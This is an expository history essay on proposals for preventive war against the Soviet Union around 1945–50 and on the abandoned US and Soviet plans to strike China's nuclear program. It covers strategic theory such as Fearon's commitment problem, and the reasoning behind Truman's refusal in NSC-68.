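# Preventive strikes on the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programs that were considered and abandoned

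## What is a preventive strike, and when does its logic tempt a government?

Three times in the first decades of the nuclear age, a great power considered attacking a rival's nuclear program and then held back. Around 1949–50, as the American monopoly on atomic bombs ended, some Americans argued for war on the Soviet Union before its arsenal could grow. The government refused, and the Soviet arsenal grew. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, established from declassified files that in 1963–64 American officials began contingency plans for air attacks on China's nuclear plants and considered a raid by commandos from Taiwan. The United States did not attack, and China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. In 1969 Soviet officials informally asked other governments how they would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear facilities, but the Soviet Union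 did not carry one out.

A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have, or has only on a small scale, when the rival is not about to attack. A government launches a preemptive strike because it believes the other side is about to attack. *Striking First*, a 2006 RAND Corporation study, describes preemption as a bet that it is better to strike first than second, and prevention as a bet that it is better to fight sooner than later.

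The usual example of preemption is the Six-Day War of June 1967, when Israel expected a coordinated assault by its neighbors and wrecked their air forces in a surprise attack. An example of prevention is Israel's bombing of Osirak, an Iraqi reactor, in June 1981. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but Israeli leaders feared that the reactor might one day help it make them. A government considering preemption has to find out what existing forces are about to do, while one considering prevention has to guess at weapons nobody has built yet and at the intentions of whoever will control them.

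The line between preventive and preemptive strikes is less clear than the definitions suggest. Even the strike on Osirak had some urgency, because Israeli leaders thought they would soon lose the chance to deal with a danger that was still years off. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, notes that some scholars draw the line by how soon the enemy attack is due, and others by whether military technology rewards whoever shoots first. A cautious leader who assumes the worst may also come to see a rival's rearmament as an attack already under way. In *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012), which discusses a book by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, Betts objects that Trachtenberg gives too little weight to the distinction. Betts thinks preemption is clearly easier to justify than prevention.

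International law mostly supports Betts's position. *Striking First* describes true preemption as a lawful use of force in self-defense and prevention as usually unlawful, which makes a preventive attack more politically damaging. In *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, however, the strategist Colin Gray (2007) reads the right of self-defense broadly enough to cover both, and concedes that on this reading the law hardly constrains a state. He calls preventive war "a war of discretion", which fits the three cases well, because in each the planners feared what the rival could do in some years' time and had a choice about whether to attack.

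### The closing window

A government that expects to lose its lead over a rival has a reason to fight that has little to do with their current dispute. Levy's *Preventive War* sums up this reasoning as "better now than later". Levy's earlier article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, ties the strength of the motive to four expectations: how fast the state is losing ground, how far behind it will end up, how likely a later war is, and how likely it is to win a war now with bearable losses. A state with an enormous advantage could win with the fewest losses, but the same advantage means it has little to fear yet, so Levy expects its motive to be weak.

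Nuclear weapons make the problem more acute because the rival's power jumps when it gets a bomb, after years of having nothing it can use. Leaders on the other side can estimate when they will lose their chance to strike.

Relative decline alone does not explain why a state would fight. War destroys things that both sides value, so some bargain should leave both better off than fighting would. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) attributes the failure to reach such a bargain to a commitment problem. The rising state cannot bind itself not to use its strength later, because no higher authority can hold it to its word.

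Invented numbers can illustrate his model. Each year, two states divide something worth 1. Each state values a gain next year at 90 percent of the same gain this year, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on. The rising state has a 20 percent chance of winning a war this year and 60 percent from next year onward. Fighting subtracts 2 from whatever the declining state gets.

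If the declining state fights now, it can expect 6 (80 percent of 10, less 2). A war next year would bring it only 2 (40 percent of 10, less 2), so the rising state will then offer it terms worth just 2. Even if the rising state gives up its whole share this year to avoid war, waiting is worth only 2.8 (1 plus 90 percent of 2), and the declining state still does better to fight now.

Yet a deal that both would prefer is easy to find. If the rising state took 30 percent every year forever, the declining state would have 7 instead of 6, and the rising state would have 3, where war this year would bring it less than 2. The deal fails because next year the rising state could demand 80 percent and get it, and both of them know this. In general, war comes in the model when

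δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the weight both put on the next period (0.9 above).

In this account, neither side misreads the other or is bent on conquest. The declining state need not even expect a later attack. In Fearon's words, "it fears the peace it will have to accept". Some American officials had a similar worry about China. According to a 1961 State Department report that Burr and Richelson describe, the trouble from a Chinese bomb would be more political and psychological than military, with Asian governments drifting toward accommodation with Beijing.

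Fearon also argued that a rising state may want to give up or limit the source of its new strength, if it can do so reliably, because this removes the reason for an attack. For a nuclear program, this would mean a halt that outsiders could verify. Powell (2006) later argued that the same basic mechanism is at work in preemptive attacks, where the advantage of striking first makes promises of peace hard to believe. On that view, prevention and preemption differ more in their timing and the knowledge they require than in their underlying logic.

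The preventive motive is rarely enough on its own to cause a war. Levy could not think of any war for which it was a sufficient cause, and he cites the Soviet and Chinese bombs as shifts in power that the United States did not use force to block.

### A simple test

Whether to act on the motive is a matter of odds and costs. The inequality below is an illustration, and none of the governments used it. A strike pays only if

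p × T × h > q × W + C

The left side is the gain. The chance that the strike destroys what matters is p. T is the delay, meaning the years the strike adds before the rival gets the capability, after its rebuilding is counted. The harm that the attacker avoids in each of those years is h, and it includes the risk of a worse war later on. The right side is the price. With probability q the strike sets off a wider war, which costs W. C is the political cost, which the attacker pays even if the raid goes perfectly: angry allies, condemnation abroad, opposition at home, and perhaps other governments that decide to get bombs of their own sooner. (For the sum to make sense, h, W and C have to be in the same unit, whatever it is.)

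Levy lists much the same factors in deciding on a preventive strike: the likelihood of crippling the capability, the time the adversary needs to rebuild, and the probability and cost of a response. He adds that if rebuilding takes only a few years, the benefit may be too temporary to be worth the risk. The rebuilding time, T, is also easy to overestimate, because a government that has suffered one raid will prepare for the next. *Striking First* notes how successfully Iraq made its program harder to attack after 1981.

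For an attack on a major power, q × W tends to outweigh the other terms. Suppose a strike has an 80 percent chance of success and, if it succeeds, would delay the program by four years. The expected gain is 3.2 years of avoided harm. If a wider war would do as much harm as a thousand such years would avoid, then a chance of war above roughly one in 300 cancels the gain, even before C is counted. No intelligence service can tell a leader whether the chance of war is one in 100 or one in 1,000. Gray, who thinks prevention is sometimes necessary, acknowledges that the assessment must rest on "cost-benefit analysis (or guesswork)".

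Leaders may also weigh war now against waiting unevenly. Levy cites the nuclear strategist Bernard Brodie's point that politicians bear the consequences of a war they start now but can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors, which favors waiting. He contrasts this with psychological research in which people facing a loss take larger risks than they otherwise would, which could favor a strike. Both tendencies are plausible, and it isn't obvious which should be stronger when a rival is about to get the bomb.

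The terms q and C depend heavily on what third countries do. On one reading, the Soviet soundings of 1969 were an attempt to estimate both.

### Why a bomb program offers targets

How large p and T can be depends on how a country makes a bomb. The hardest part of a first bomb is getting the fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that sustains the explosive chain reaction. Both ways of getting it required heavy industry, although Burr and Richelson write that they were no great mystery by the mid-1950s.

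The plutonium route needs two key facilities, a nuclear reactor and a reprocessing plant, as IEER's *Fissile Material Basics* explains. In the reactor, uranium-238, the common form of uranium, absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. The reprocessing plant then chemically separates the plutonium from the leftover uranium and intensely radioactive waste in the spent fuel. An attacker who destroys either facility interrupts the supply.

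The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* describes the other route, in which a country must mine, process and enrich uranium ore. Enrichment is the difficult step. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a bomb needs, and weapons material is at least 90 percent uranium-235. In gaseous diffusion, the method China used, operators turn the uranium into a gas and pump it against porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are lighter and pass through slightly more easily. Each barrier enriches the mixture by less than half a percent, so the plant must repeat the step thousands of times, with a compressor at every stage and an enormous supply of electricity.

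Such plants are therefore big, expensive and impossible to move, and a country at the start of its program has very few of them. According to Swegle (2021), China built its diffusion plant near Lanzhou, on a site first planned for an aircraft factory, and its reactor and reprocessing works at Jiuquan in the Gobi Desert. In *China's HEU and Plutonium Production and Stocks*, Zhang counts only two plants that ever made uranium for Chinese weapons: Lanzhou, from January 1964, and Heping, which opened in the 1970s. Zhang also records that the first plutonium reactor, at Jiuquan, did not start up until 1966, so the material for the October 1964 test came from Lanzhou alone. American analysts were expecting a plutonium bomb, which shows that p depends on knowing which plant matters. President Kennedy saw the appeal of having so few targets. William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, recalled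 him thinking aloud about an anonymous airplane that might destroy the Chinese facilities, since "they've only got a couple".

Aircrews can hit a plutonium plant that analysts have watched for years in photographs, but nobody can count on finding the plutonium, or the bomb, once a truck has driven it away. Eight kilograms of plutonium takes up less than a liter, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programs, assumes that amount is enough for a first-generation bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

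### A program, an arsenal or a state

Talk of "taking out" a rival's nuclear capability can refer to very different targets, and arguments about prevention often slide from one to another.

A program that has not yet produced a bomb consists of plants, laboratories and people. If an attacker misses a plant, the strike delays the program less, but the target country still has no nuclear weapon with which to retaliate. Gray therefore has a point when he insists that intelligence need only be "good enough". China's program was at this stage until October 1964, and the Soviet Union's until August 1949.

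A preventive strike is much harder once the target has even a small arsenal. The attacker must find the bombs as well as the plants, and *Striking First* treats the ability to destroy all the bombs as a minimum requirement except in the most desperate circumstances, since one surviving bomb could destroy a city. In the inequality, p becomes the chance of destroying every weapon, and W rises sharply. Moscow faced this problem in 1969, nearly five years after the first Chinese test, even though its soundings were about striking facilities.

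The largest target is the state itself. A government that still wants nuclear plants can rebuild them, and *Striking First* concludes that removing a nuclear threat for good will generally mean replacing the regime that chose to build the weapons. Around 1950, Americans debated preventive war in this full sense, a war to break Soviet power. The Soviet nuclear test of August 1949 had made such a war even more dangerous, because the Soviet Union now had the bomb.

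Only the American planning of 1963–64 concerned a rival that did not yet have the bomb. In 1950 and 1969, an attacker could at most have struck before the rival's few weapons grew into a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force.

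## Who urged war on the Soviet Union while America led in atomic bombs?

The people who talked of war with the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1950 wanted different things. A few wanted to bomb it without warning. Others wanted to make a demand first and fight only if Moscow refused. Some military officers wanted permission to strike first once a Soviet attack looked near, which is closer to preemption than to preventive war. Later writers often group them together. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, for instance, names both Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill as exponents of the logic of nuclear preventive war, although both men wanted to send an ultimatum. The number of people who advocated preventive war depends a good deal on whether ultimatums count.

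### Denying the bomb to others

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the American bomb. In 1945 he expected the Soviet Union to need twenty years to make its own, according to the history of the project by OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information. He thought the bomb would give the United States a long military and diplomatic advantage. James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, hoped to use the monopoly to make Moscow more manageable. Neither man was calling for an attack, and a government that expected to stay ahead for twenty years had no reason to fear that its chance to attack would soon pass.

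Groves went further in a memorandum of January 1946, which appears in the State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*. If the United States were truly realistic, he wrote, it would let no foreign power outside its firm alliances make or possess atomic weapons. If such a country started to make them, the United States would destroy its capacity to do so before it became a threat. Groves was describing a preventive strike in the narrow sense of an attack on a weapons program. But he stated a general rule, named no country or date, and plainly doubted that his government was realistic enough to follow it.

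Others also had doubts about using force. In April 1946 the American delegation preparing a plan for international control of atomic energy discussed with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer what would happen to a country that broke the rules. John Hancock, a delegation member, wrote afterward that an atomic attack on a nation merely for stepping out of line would put a great strain on "the moral fibre of America". He recalled that everyone had known what Germany and Japan were doing before the war, yet the other powers had not prepared, and he called this the crux of the issue. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, did not propose using force either. In a 1946 paper that the State Department has published, they could see no realistic inspection system that would stop a capable country from making bombs, but they wanted every effort to continue because the alternative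 was an arms race.

Churchill, then leader of the opposition in Britain, wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war. Lewis Douglas, the American ambassador in London, reported his views to the State Department in a top secret letter of April 1948, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Under Secretary*. Churchill believed that war would become certain once the Soviet Union had the bomb. He therefore wanted the West to tell the Soviets at once to leave Berlin and eastern Germany and withdraw to the Polish frontier, or "we will raze their cities", and he expected them to yield.

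Churchill wanted to act before the Soviets had the bomb, but his terms would have taken their part of Germany and left them their atomic program. Even if they had accepted, war would still have been coming by his own reasoning. Douglas mentioned the "practical infirmities" of Churchill's suggestion without listing them. He agreed that only a show of resolve would stop Moscow, but thought that such a show, along with the recovery of Western Europe, might deter the Soviets even after they had the bomb. The two men differed mainly on this point, and anyone who shared Douglas's view had much less reason to want a war in 1948.

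### Bertrand Russell's ultimatum

The philosopher Bertrand Russell made a similar case in public. He thought that separate states with atomic bombs would sooner or later use them on one another, so he wanted a world government with overwhelming armed force. He saw the Soviet Union as the main obstacle. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy. When Moscow would not accept the plan, Russell wanted the West to demand that it do so, under threat of war. Strategists call using threats to make another state do something compellence, as distinct from deterrence, which aims to stop a state from acting.

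Scholars disagree about whether Russell advocated preventive war. In *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, Perkins (1994) finds that Russell never called for war unconditionally. According to Perkins, from 1945 to 1947 Russell advocated war only if the Soviets refused international control, and he thought they would probably give in.

In a speech published in January 1948, Russell called it "highly probable" that the Soviet government would give way on atomic energy if the rest of the world were ready to fight over it. If it did not, he said, a war in the next year or two might be short, since only one side would have atomic bombs. In December 1947 he imagined an alliance powerful enough to invite Russia to join and add, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you".

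Russell's confidence that the Soviets would comply faded in 1948, after the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia. In March he offered no opinion on whether they would. In May he wrote privately to Walter Marseille, an American psychiatrist, that "Communism must be wiped out" and that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. Perkins considers this letter the only place where Russell urged a threat he expected to fail, and calls the position morally offensive.

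In a later article in the same journal, *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, Blitz (2002) objects to the label altogether. He argues that Russell aimed to prevent a war, which the Soviets could have avoided by agreeing to controls. He compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect about the death penalty to get a confession, rather than a prosecutor who asks for it after the verdict. On this reading, Russell's estimate of how likely the Soviets were to comply matters little, since a threat can be worth making even if it will probably fail.

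Much of the argument concerns a talk Russell gave at Westminster School in London in November 1948. A listener asked about Britain's chances of surviving another war. Russell replied that "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in" there were three alternatives: war before the Russians had the bomb, war after they had it, or submission. He dismissed submission as unthinkable and said the choice between the other two was clear, at least to him. Newspapers reported that he had called for war, which he denied within days. Nigel Lawson, who heard the talk as a pupil and later became Britain's finance minister, remembered it half a century later as a plea for an American nuclear attack. Blitz thinks listeners forgot the "if" and the main part of the talk, in which Russell had advised strengthening the Western alliance in the hope that the Russians would see they could not win.

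The texts support Blitz on Russell's motive and Perkins on calling the policy preventive war. Russell never publicly called for a surprise attack, and he would have preferred a Soviet surrender on the issue to any war. But if Moscow had refused, the West would have started a war to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, at a time chosen because only the West had it. That would have been a preventive war, whatever Russell hoped for. He recognized this. In October 1945 he wrote that if the Soviets would not join his confederation, a pretext for war "would not be difficult to find". When the BBC asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he said, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it," and explained that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". Blitz attributes the first answer to exasperation after years of hostile questions, which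 may be right, but the second is a logical account of what his threat required.

Perkins probably overstates how exceptional the Marseille letter was. A month before it, in an article that Blitz analyzes, Russell had ranked an agreed division of the world first among the possible futures and "a war soon, ending in an American victory" second. He did not believe that anyone could persuade the Russians that they would lose, and wrote "therefore I expect a war". The article recommended arming Western Europe and did not mention an ultimatum, so it was not a call to attack, but it does show that Russell was publicly pessimistic by the spring of 1948.

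Russell and Churchill both relied on the guess that Moscow would back down. But in the 1947 article that proposed containing the Soviet Union, the American diplomat George Kennan warned that tactless threats could put Soviet leaders in a position where they could not yield, even if yielding was the sensible choice. Blitz considers it a weakness in Russell's case that he never answered Kennan. If Kennan was right, an ultimatum would quite likely have started the war it was meant to avoid.

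### Officers and the first blow

After Pearl Harbor, and with no reliable defense against bombers, American officers worried instead about how the country could survive a surprise atomic attack. Many concluded that it would have to strike first.

Orvil Anderson, an Air Force general, made the case most clearly. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) quotes a 1947 report on the bombing of Japan, written mainly by Anderson. According to the report, an enemy has committed "an overt act of war" when it builds a force intended for America's eventual destruction, so destroying that force before anyone can use it is defense and not aggression. That year Anderson became commandant of the Air War College, where he lectured senior officers on the same theme. He argued that most bombers would reach their targets and that the only defense was to destroy the enemy's ability to produce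 bombers.

Other officers came close to urging preventive war in print. In an Air Force journal in 1947, Dale Smith proposed sending bombers on one-way missions over the Soviet Union and wrote that "the best defense is the first offense in force". A year later, in the same journal, Colonel Matthew Deichelmann hoped that a better-informed public would give its leaders the power to act against an enemy that was preparing to attack. Both men may have meant preemption rather than prevention. Admiral Ralph Ofstie unmistakably meant prevention. In a classified memorandum to the Navy's General Board in April 1948, he strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons.

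The document that carried the idea to the highest level of government is ambiguous in the same way. The Joint Chiefs appointed a board under Karl Compton, the president of MIT, to evaluate the 1946 tests of American atomic bombs on ships at Bikini, in the Pacific. In its final report, in December 1947, the board went well beyond the tests, arguing that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defense and that the country had to be prepared to use them "before a potential enemy can inflict significant damage upon us".

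The Joint Chiefs agreed that the president should consider such a change. They bracketed the relevant paragraphs and sent the report to the White House with a letter acknowledging that the decision was political and his to make. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, attached a letter explaining that, under the bracketed passages, Congress would redefine aggression and "incipient attack", and the president would have a duty, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" in order to prevent an atomic attack. Gentile reads this as a proposed turn toward preventive war, with Forrestal's odd use of "retaliation" as a hedge. Most of the language fits preemption better, because the president was to respond to an attack in its early stages. But if Congress had defined an incipient attack as loosely as Anderson defined an act of war, the definition would have included a Soviet bomb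 factory.

The war plans of these years are weaker evidence of support for preventive war than they may look. Perkins says the Defense Department advocated unconditional preventive war from 1946 to 1950, and cites secret plans such as Broiler, which he says featured surprise nuclear attacks. Gentile's more detailed account gives this claim little support. Broiler, which the Joint Chiefs approved in November 1947, set out how to fight a total war, with an early atomic campaign against Soviet industry. By 1948 the planners assumed that American and British troops would retreat across Europe and try to hold the Soviets at the Rhine. They would hardly have assumed a retreat if they had expected to choose when the war began. Military staffs plan for wars that their governments have no intention of starting, and Gentile concludes that preventive war never became official policy.

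### From keeping a monopoly to using a lead

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, about sixteen years ahead of Groves's estimate. Five days later, before the West knew of the test, Russell published the last version of his argument. He wrote that the Russians might soon have the bomb, so the West should use its temporary advantage to insist on the measures that would make the world safer, "even to the point of war". His argument assumed that the Russians did not yet have the bomb, and news of the test later in September showed that they did. Russell later told journalists that there had once been something to be said for trying to bully the Russians into accepting the Baruch Plan, but that "you cannot give those terms any longer".

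After the Soviet test, a war could no longer keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, so those who still wanted one argued for fighting while the United States had many bombs and its rival had few. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) set out this argument for a general audience. It said American superiority would never again be as great, even if the United States kept producing more bombs every month, because what mattered was having enough to destroy the other side. According to the magazine, most military men were convinced that the Russians might soon have a couple of hundred bombs, enough to wreck the centers of American industry.

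The best-known call for an attack comes from John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory and had worked on the atomic bomb. To anyone who suggested bombing the Soviets tomorrow, he supposedly replied, "I say why not today?" and added that if someone proposed five o'clock, he would ask why not one. Blitz observes that, unlike Russell's threat, this proposal gave the Soviets no way to avoid being bombed.

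The evidence that von Neumann said it is thin. Blitz traces the quotation from William Poundstone's book *Prisoner's Dilemma* to an earlier biography by Steve Heims, and from there to an article by Clay Blair in *Life* magazine. Blair dated the remark to 1950 but published it in February 1957, just after von Neumann's death. All three citations therefore rest on one journalist's report, which von Neumann could not confirm or correct. He may well have said it, and Blair described him as an advocate of preventive war in general. But the line reads like an often-retold anecdote, and it would be unwise to treat it as a considered proposal, let alone as advice to the government.

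### Matthews and Anderson

In August 1950 the argument became a public scandal. North Korea had invaded the South two months earlier, and American troops were fighting there. On 25 August Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, gave a speech at the Boston Navy Yard. He said the country should get ready to ward off any attack and then, "reversing the traditional attitude of a democracy", openly declare its aim of a world at peace. To get it, he said, Americans should be willing to pay any price, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace".

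The next day's *New York Times* reported the speech on its front page as a call for a "war for peace". TIME described Matthews as proposing "a war of aggression for peace", which sounds more like a bombing raid than the wording in the passage Gentile quotes. That passage speaks of a war "to compel cooperation", which is closer to Russell's idea of forcing Moscow to accept terms. Matthews's proposal was more official than Russell's but vaguer, because he did not say in that passage what the terms would be or how Moscow could satisfy them.

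The State Department immediately announced that Matthews's speech did not represent American policy and that the United States did not favor starting any kind of war. On 1 September President Truman said in a broadcast that the country did not believe in aggressive or preventive war, which he called a weapon of dictators. Matthews kept his post for the time being.

Anderson recommended preventive war in a newspaper interview only days after Matthews's speech and offered to carry it out. Given the order, he said, "I can break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week." General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, suspended him and removed him from the Air War College. According to Gentile, Anderson was punished for publicly challenging the official policy of containment and frightening the American people. He had taught much the same doctrine at the college for three years without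 losing his job. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote to him on 2 September that the affair had put Anderson's view before the nation "in a much more forceful and commanding way" than would otherwise have been possible.

TIME explained what was wrong with Anderson's offer. His "nests" were obviously the factories, and bombing them would not destroy the weapons the Soviets had already made and hidden. The magazine put that stockpile at probably more than 10 and fewer than 60 weapons, enough for a dreadful retaliation. Meanwhile the Red Army would overrun Western Europe, which would be worth more to Moscow than everything American bombers could destroy in Russia.

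TIME also reported that talk of preventive war stayed "on the tongues of the American people" after Truman had quieted it among officials. It said few Americans still believed that anyone could appease the Kremlin or reason with it, and few were content to wait for the Communists to strike. This news magazine's impression of the public mood is reasonable evidence that people were discussing the idea, but it does not show how many would have supported an attack. People who wanted to do something about Russian bombs could have wanted more American bombs, more allies or better air defenses.

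### How far up the idea reached

Accounts differ on how much support preventive war had. Brodie said in 1959 that before 1950 it had been a "live issue" among "a very small but earnest minority of American citizens". Truman recalled in his memoirs that many people in the military had advocated it, which he thought foolish: "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." According to the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on his later work, the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who wrote about the period in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), thinks the impulse was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars have recognized. *War for Peace* (Buhite and Hamel, 1990) covers the question up to 1955, well after Anderson was removed.

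These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because a minority can be very small in the country as a whole and still be conspicuous among the people who plan for atomic war. Anderson trained senior officers and Matthews headed a military department, so men who held such views, or at least came near them, could rise high in the American government.

Above that level, the documents Gentile examines don't show the Joint Chiefs as a body, the secretary of defense or the president proposing to start a war with the Soviet Union while no attack was in sight. The Joint Chiefs and Forrestal did pass a proposal for striking first to the president, without endorsing or discrediting it, but it mostly concerned enemy attacks that had already begun to take shape. In April 1950, four months before Matthews spoke in Boston, NSC-68, the administration's secret review of its strategy, acknowledged that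 some Americans favored "a deliberate decision to go to war" in the near future, advised against it and gave reasons.

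## Why did Truman and Eisenhower refuse preventive war?

The United States could not have won a quick war against the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, even while it alone had atomic bombs. Its leaders knew this from studies by their own officers. They also objected to starting a war on political and moral grounds, so it is hard to tell which reasons decided the matter.

### What an attack could have done

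For most of the nuclear monopoly, the American arsenal was very small. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives official totals for each year. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a reference work of historical statistics, gives higher ones. The official figures are probably more reliable because they come from the government's own records, but both series rise similarly steeply from a low start.

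| Year | Bombs, Department of Energy | Bombs, Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

The bomber force was weak too. Drawing on histories of the Strategic Air Command, which was responsible for long-range bombing, Battle (2026) reports in *Atomic Cowboys* that in 1947 the command had half the people it needed and only 22 B-29 bombers that could carry an atomic bomb. A separate agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, kept the bombs. B-29 crews would not have had enough fuel to return from some distant targets, and the photographs in their target folders were often out of date. The United States had no spies inside the Soviet Union before 1949. General Curtis LeMay took over the command in October 1948 and dismissed its senior officers, but it needed several more years to become the force people later feared.

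Some of this weakness was Truman's choice. In 1948 the armed services asked for $29 billion for the next budget, and he gave them about $14 billion, partly because he feared that visible rearmament would provoke the Soviets into war. If he had meant to exploit the nuclear monopoly, he would presumably have bought bombers faster.

In October 1948 the secretary of defense asked the Joint Chiefs what the planned atomic offensive would achieve. Six officers, two from each service, answered in May 1949 under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon, three months before the first Soviet test. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) examined the opening phase of a war plan called Trojan, in which bombers would attack 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days. The officers estimated that the attacks could kill as many as 2.7 million people and cause 4 million other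 casualties, and that Soviet industry would temporarily lose 30 to 40 percent of its capacity.

Harmon's committee did not expect the bombing to make the Soviet government surrender or to badly weaken its hold on the population. It expected most Soviet citizens to become more willing to fight, and it judged that the Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East "would not be seriously impaired".

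The bombs would fall mainly on industry, which would weaken the Soviet army too slowly because it would begin the war with weapons and supplies already made. According to intelligence estimates, Soviet forces had enough tanks, guns, ammunition and food for their first campaigns. They would run short of fuel later, and then of aircraft and spare parts. But the committee expected the heaviest ground fighting to last about 90 days, and by then Soviet troops might have overrun Western Europe, Scandinavia and much of the Middle East. Battle counts 175 Soviet and 75 Eastern European divisions in 1948, against fewer than 20 Western ones.

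The committee reached these findings by assuming, as instructed, that every bomb would reach its target. Another study was to examine whether the bombers could get through. Trojan was a plan for a war that the Soviets had started, but an American surprise attack would probably not have done much better than Harmon's figures suggested. The main advantage of surprise is that more bombers get through, and the figures already assumed that no bombs were lost on the way. Surprise could still have caught more people in the cities and left Soviet generals less ready to march, but it would not have given the West an army that could hold the Rhine.

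The Joint Chiefs broadly accepted the report, although they expected more damage to the oil industry and treated the psychological findings as informed opinion. Harmon's committee called the advantages of using the bomb early in a war "transcending" and wanted the means to deliver as many bombs as possible. But its report undermined the hope that bombing alone could win, and Russell's short war and Anderson's one-week attack both depended on that hope.

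War planners took the same view. Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the plan the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949 assumed the Allies would lose continental Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, and fight their way back as they had in 1944. He also reports that the Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for its second bomb until November 1949, or for its third until the end of December. An American attack in early 1950 would have met almost no atomic retaliation, so the deterrent was the Soviet army, as it had been throughout the American atomic monopoly.

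### The third course

On 31 January 1950 Truman asked for a review of American strategy now that the Soviet Union had the bomb. Paul Nitze, the State Department's director of policy planning, led the team that wrote it. The National Security Council's *NSC-68*, finished that April, set out four courses: continue current policies, withdraw into isolation, go to war, or build up the strength of the non-communist world much faster.

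Some supporters of war argued that the Soviet Union was already at war with the West and avoided open fighting only because it was not yet expedient, so Americans should act accordingly. Others added that free countries would probably never mobilize their resources without the crisis of a war. Nitze's team called this "a powerful argument in the light of history", but held that the considerations against war were so strong that the free world had to prove the argument wrong.

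NSC 68's first objection to preventive war was military. The case for war assumed that an American attack could gain a decisive advantage and perhaps win quickly. But the United States could mount an effective offensive only with atomic weapons, and the paper estimated, as Harmon's committee had, that these alone would not make the Kremlin give in. Soviet forces could still take most or all of Eurasia. The long struggle that followed would destroy the free institutions of Western Europe and kill many of the people the United States wanted to protect.

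The second concerned Americans. A surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans", despite Soviet provocations. The public would probably support the war once it began, but the shock of being responsible for it would be "morally corrosive". Many people would doubt that the war was just, or that their government had honestly tried every reasonable way to settle the conflict peacefully.

The third was about the world after the war. Even more people abroad would have such doubts, particularly in Western Europe and after a Soviet occupation that had killed outspoken opponents of communism. The United States would need the doubters' cooperation to build a stable international order. Without it, a military victory would bring the country hardly any closer to winning the contest of ideas, which the drafters considered the fundamental one.

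In the moral passage, Nitze's team mostly predicted how other people would judge a preventive war and what would follow from their judgment. In the simple test for a preventive strike, those predictions belong largely under C, the political cost. The team came closest to treating the war as a harm in itself in its remark about moral corrosion, but it never quite argued that preventive war would be wrong.

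Still, the drafters thought these considerations strong enough to forbid any attack except one that clearly answered a Soviet strike, either already launched or imminent. That exception allowed preemption, and they wanted American forces ready to attack, if possible, before a Soviet strike landed.

They also dismissed in passing the ultimatum that Churchill and Russell had favored. While discussing negotiations, they listed among "present realities" that the United States was not prepared to use the threat of its atomic superiority to force the Soviet Union into agreements. They gave no reasons there, perhaps because the officials who mattered already agreed.

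### Keeping the window open

The same team shared the fear that drove the advocates of war. NSC-68's chapter on atomic weapons estimated that within four years the Soviet Union would be able to seriously damage vital centers of the United States, provided that it attacked by surprise and American defenses improved no faster than planned. Later it might be able to strike a decisive first blow. The chapter also warned that if the Kremlin thought it could wipe out the American advantage in one attack, the existence of two large arsenals might be "an incitement to war" rather than a deterrent.

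Anderson could have agreed with all of that. He and NSC-68 differed on what to do before 1954. NSC-68 called for more and better atomic weapons, so that enough would survive a surprise attack to retaliate, and for better radar and air defenses, so that a surprise attack would be less likely to succeed. It also called for many more ground troops in Europe, because the West could not otherwise resist a local Soviet advance without starting a general war. NSC-68 promised that with these measures the date of greatest danger would be "pushed into the future", giving the Soviet system time to change.

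The promise was credible because the American economy was so large, and American decline was largely the result of how much the country chose to spend. NSC 68 put American output in 1949 at $255 billion and Soviet resources at about $65 billion. The United States spent 6 percent on its armed forces and the Soviet Union 14 percent, or roughly $15 billion against $9 billion. The Soviets got more fighting power per dollar because their soldiers and workers lived so poorly. But in an emergency either country could devote about half its output to foreign aid, investment and defense, which would be about $128 billion for the United States and $33 billion for the Soviet Union.

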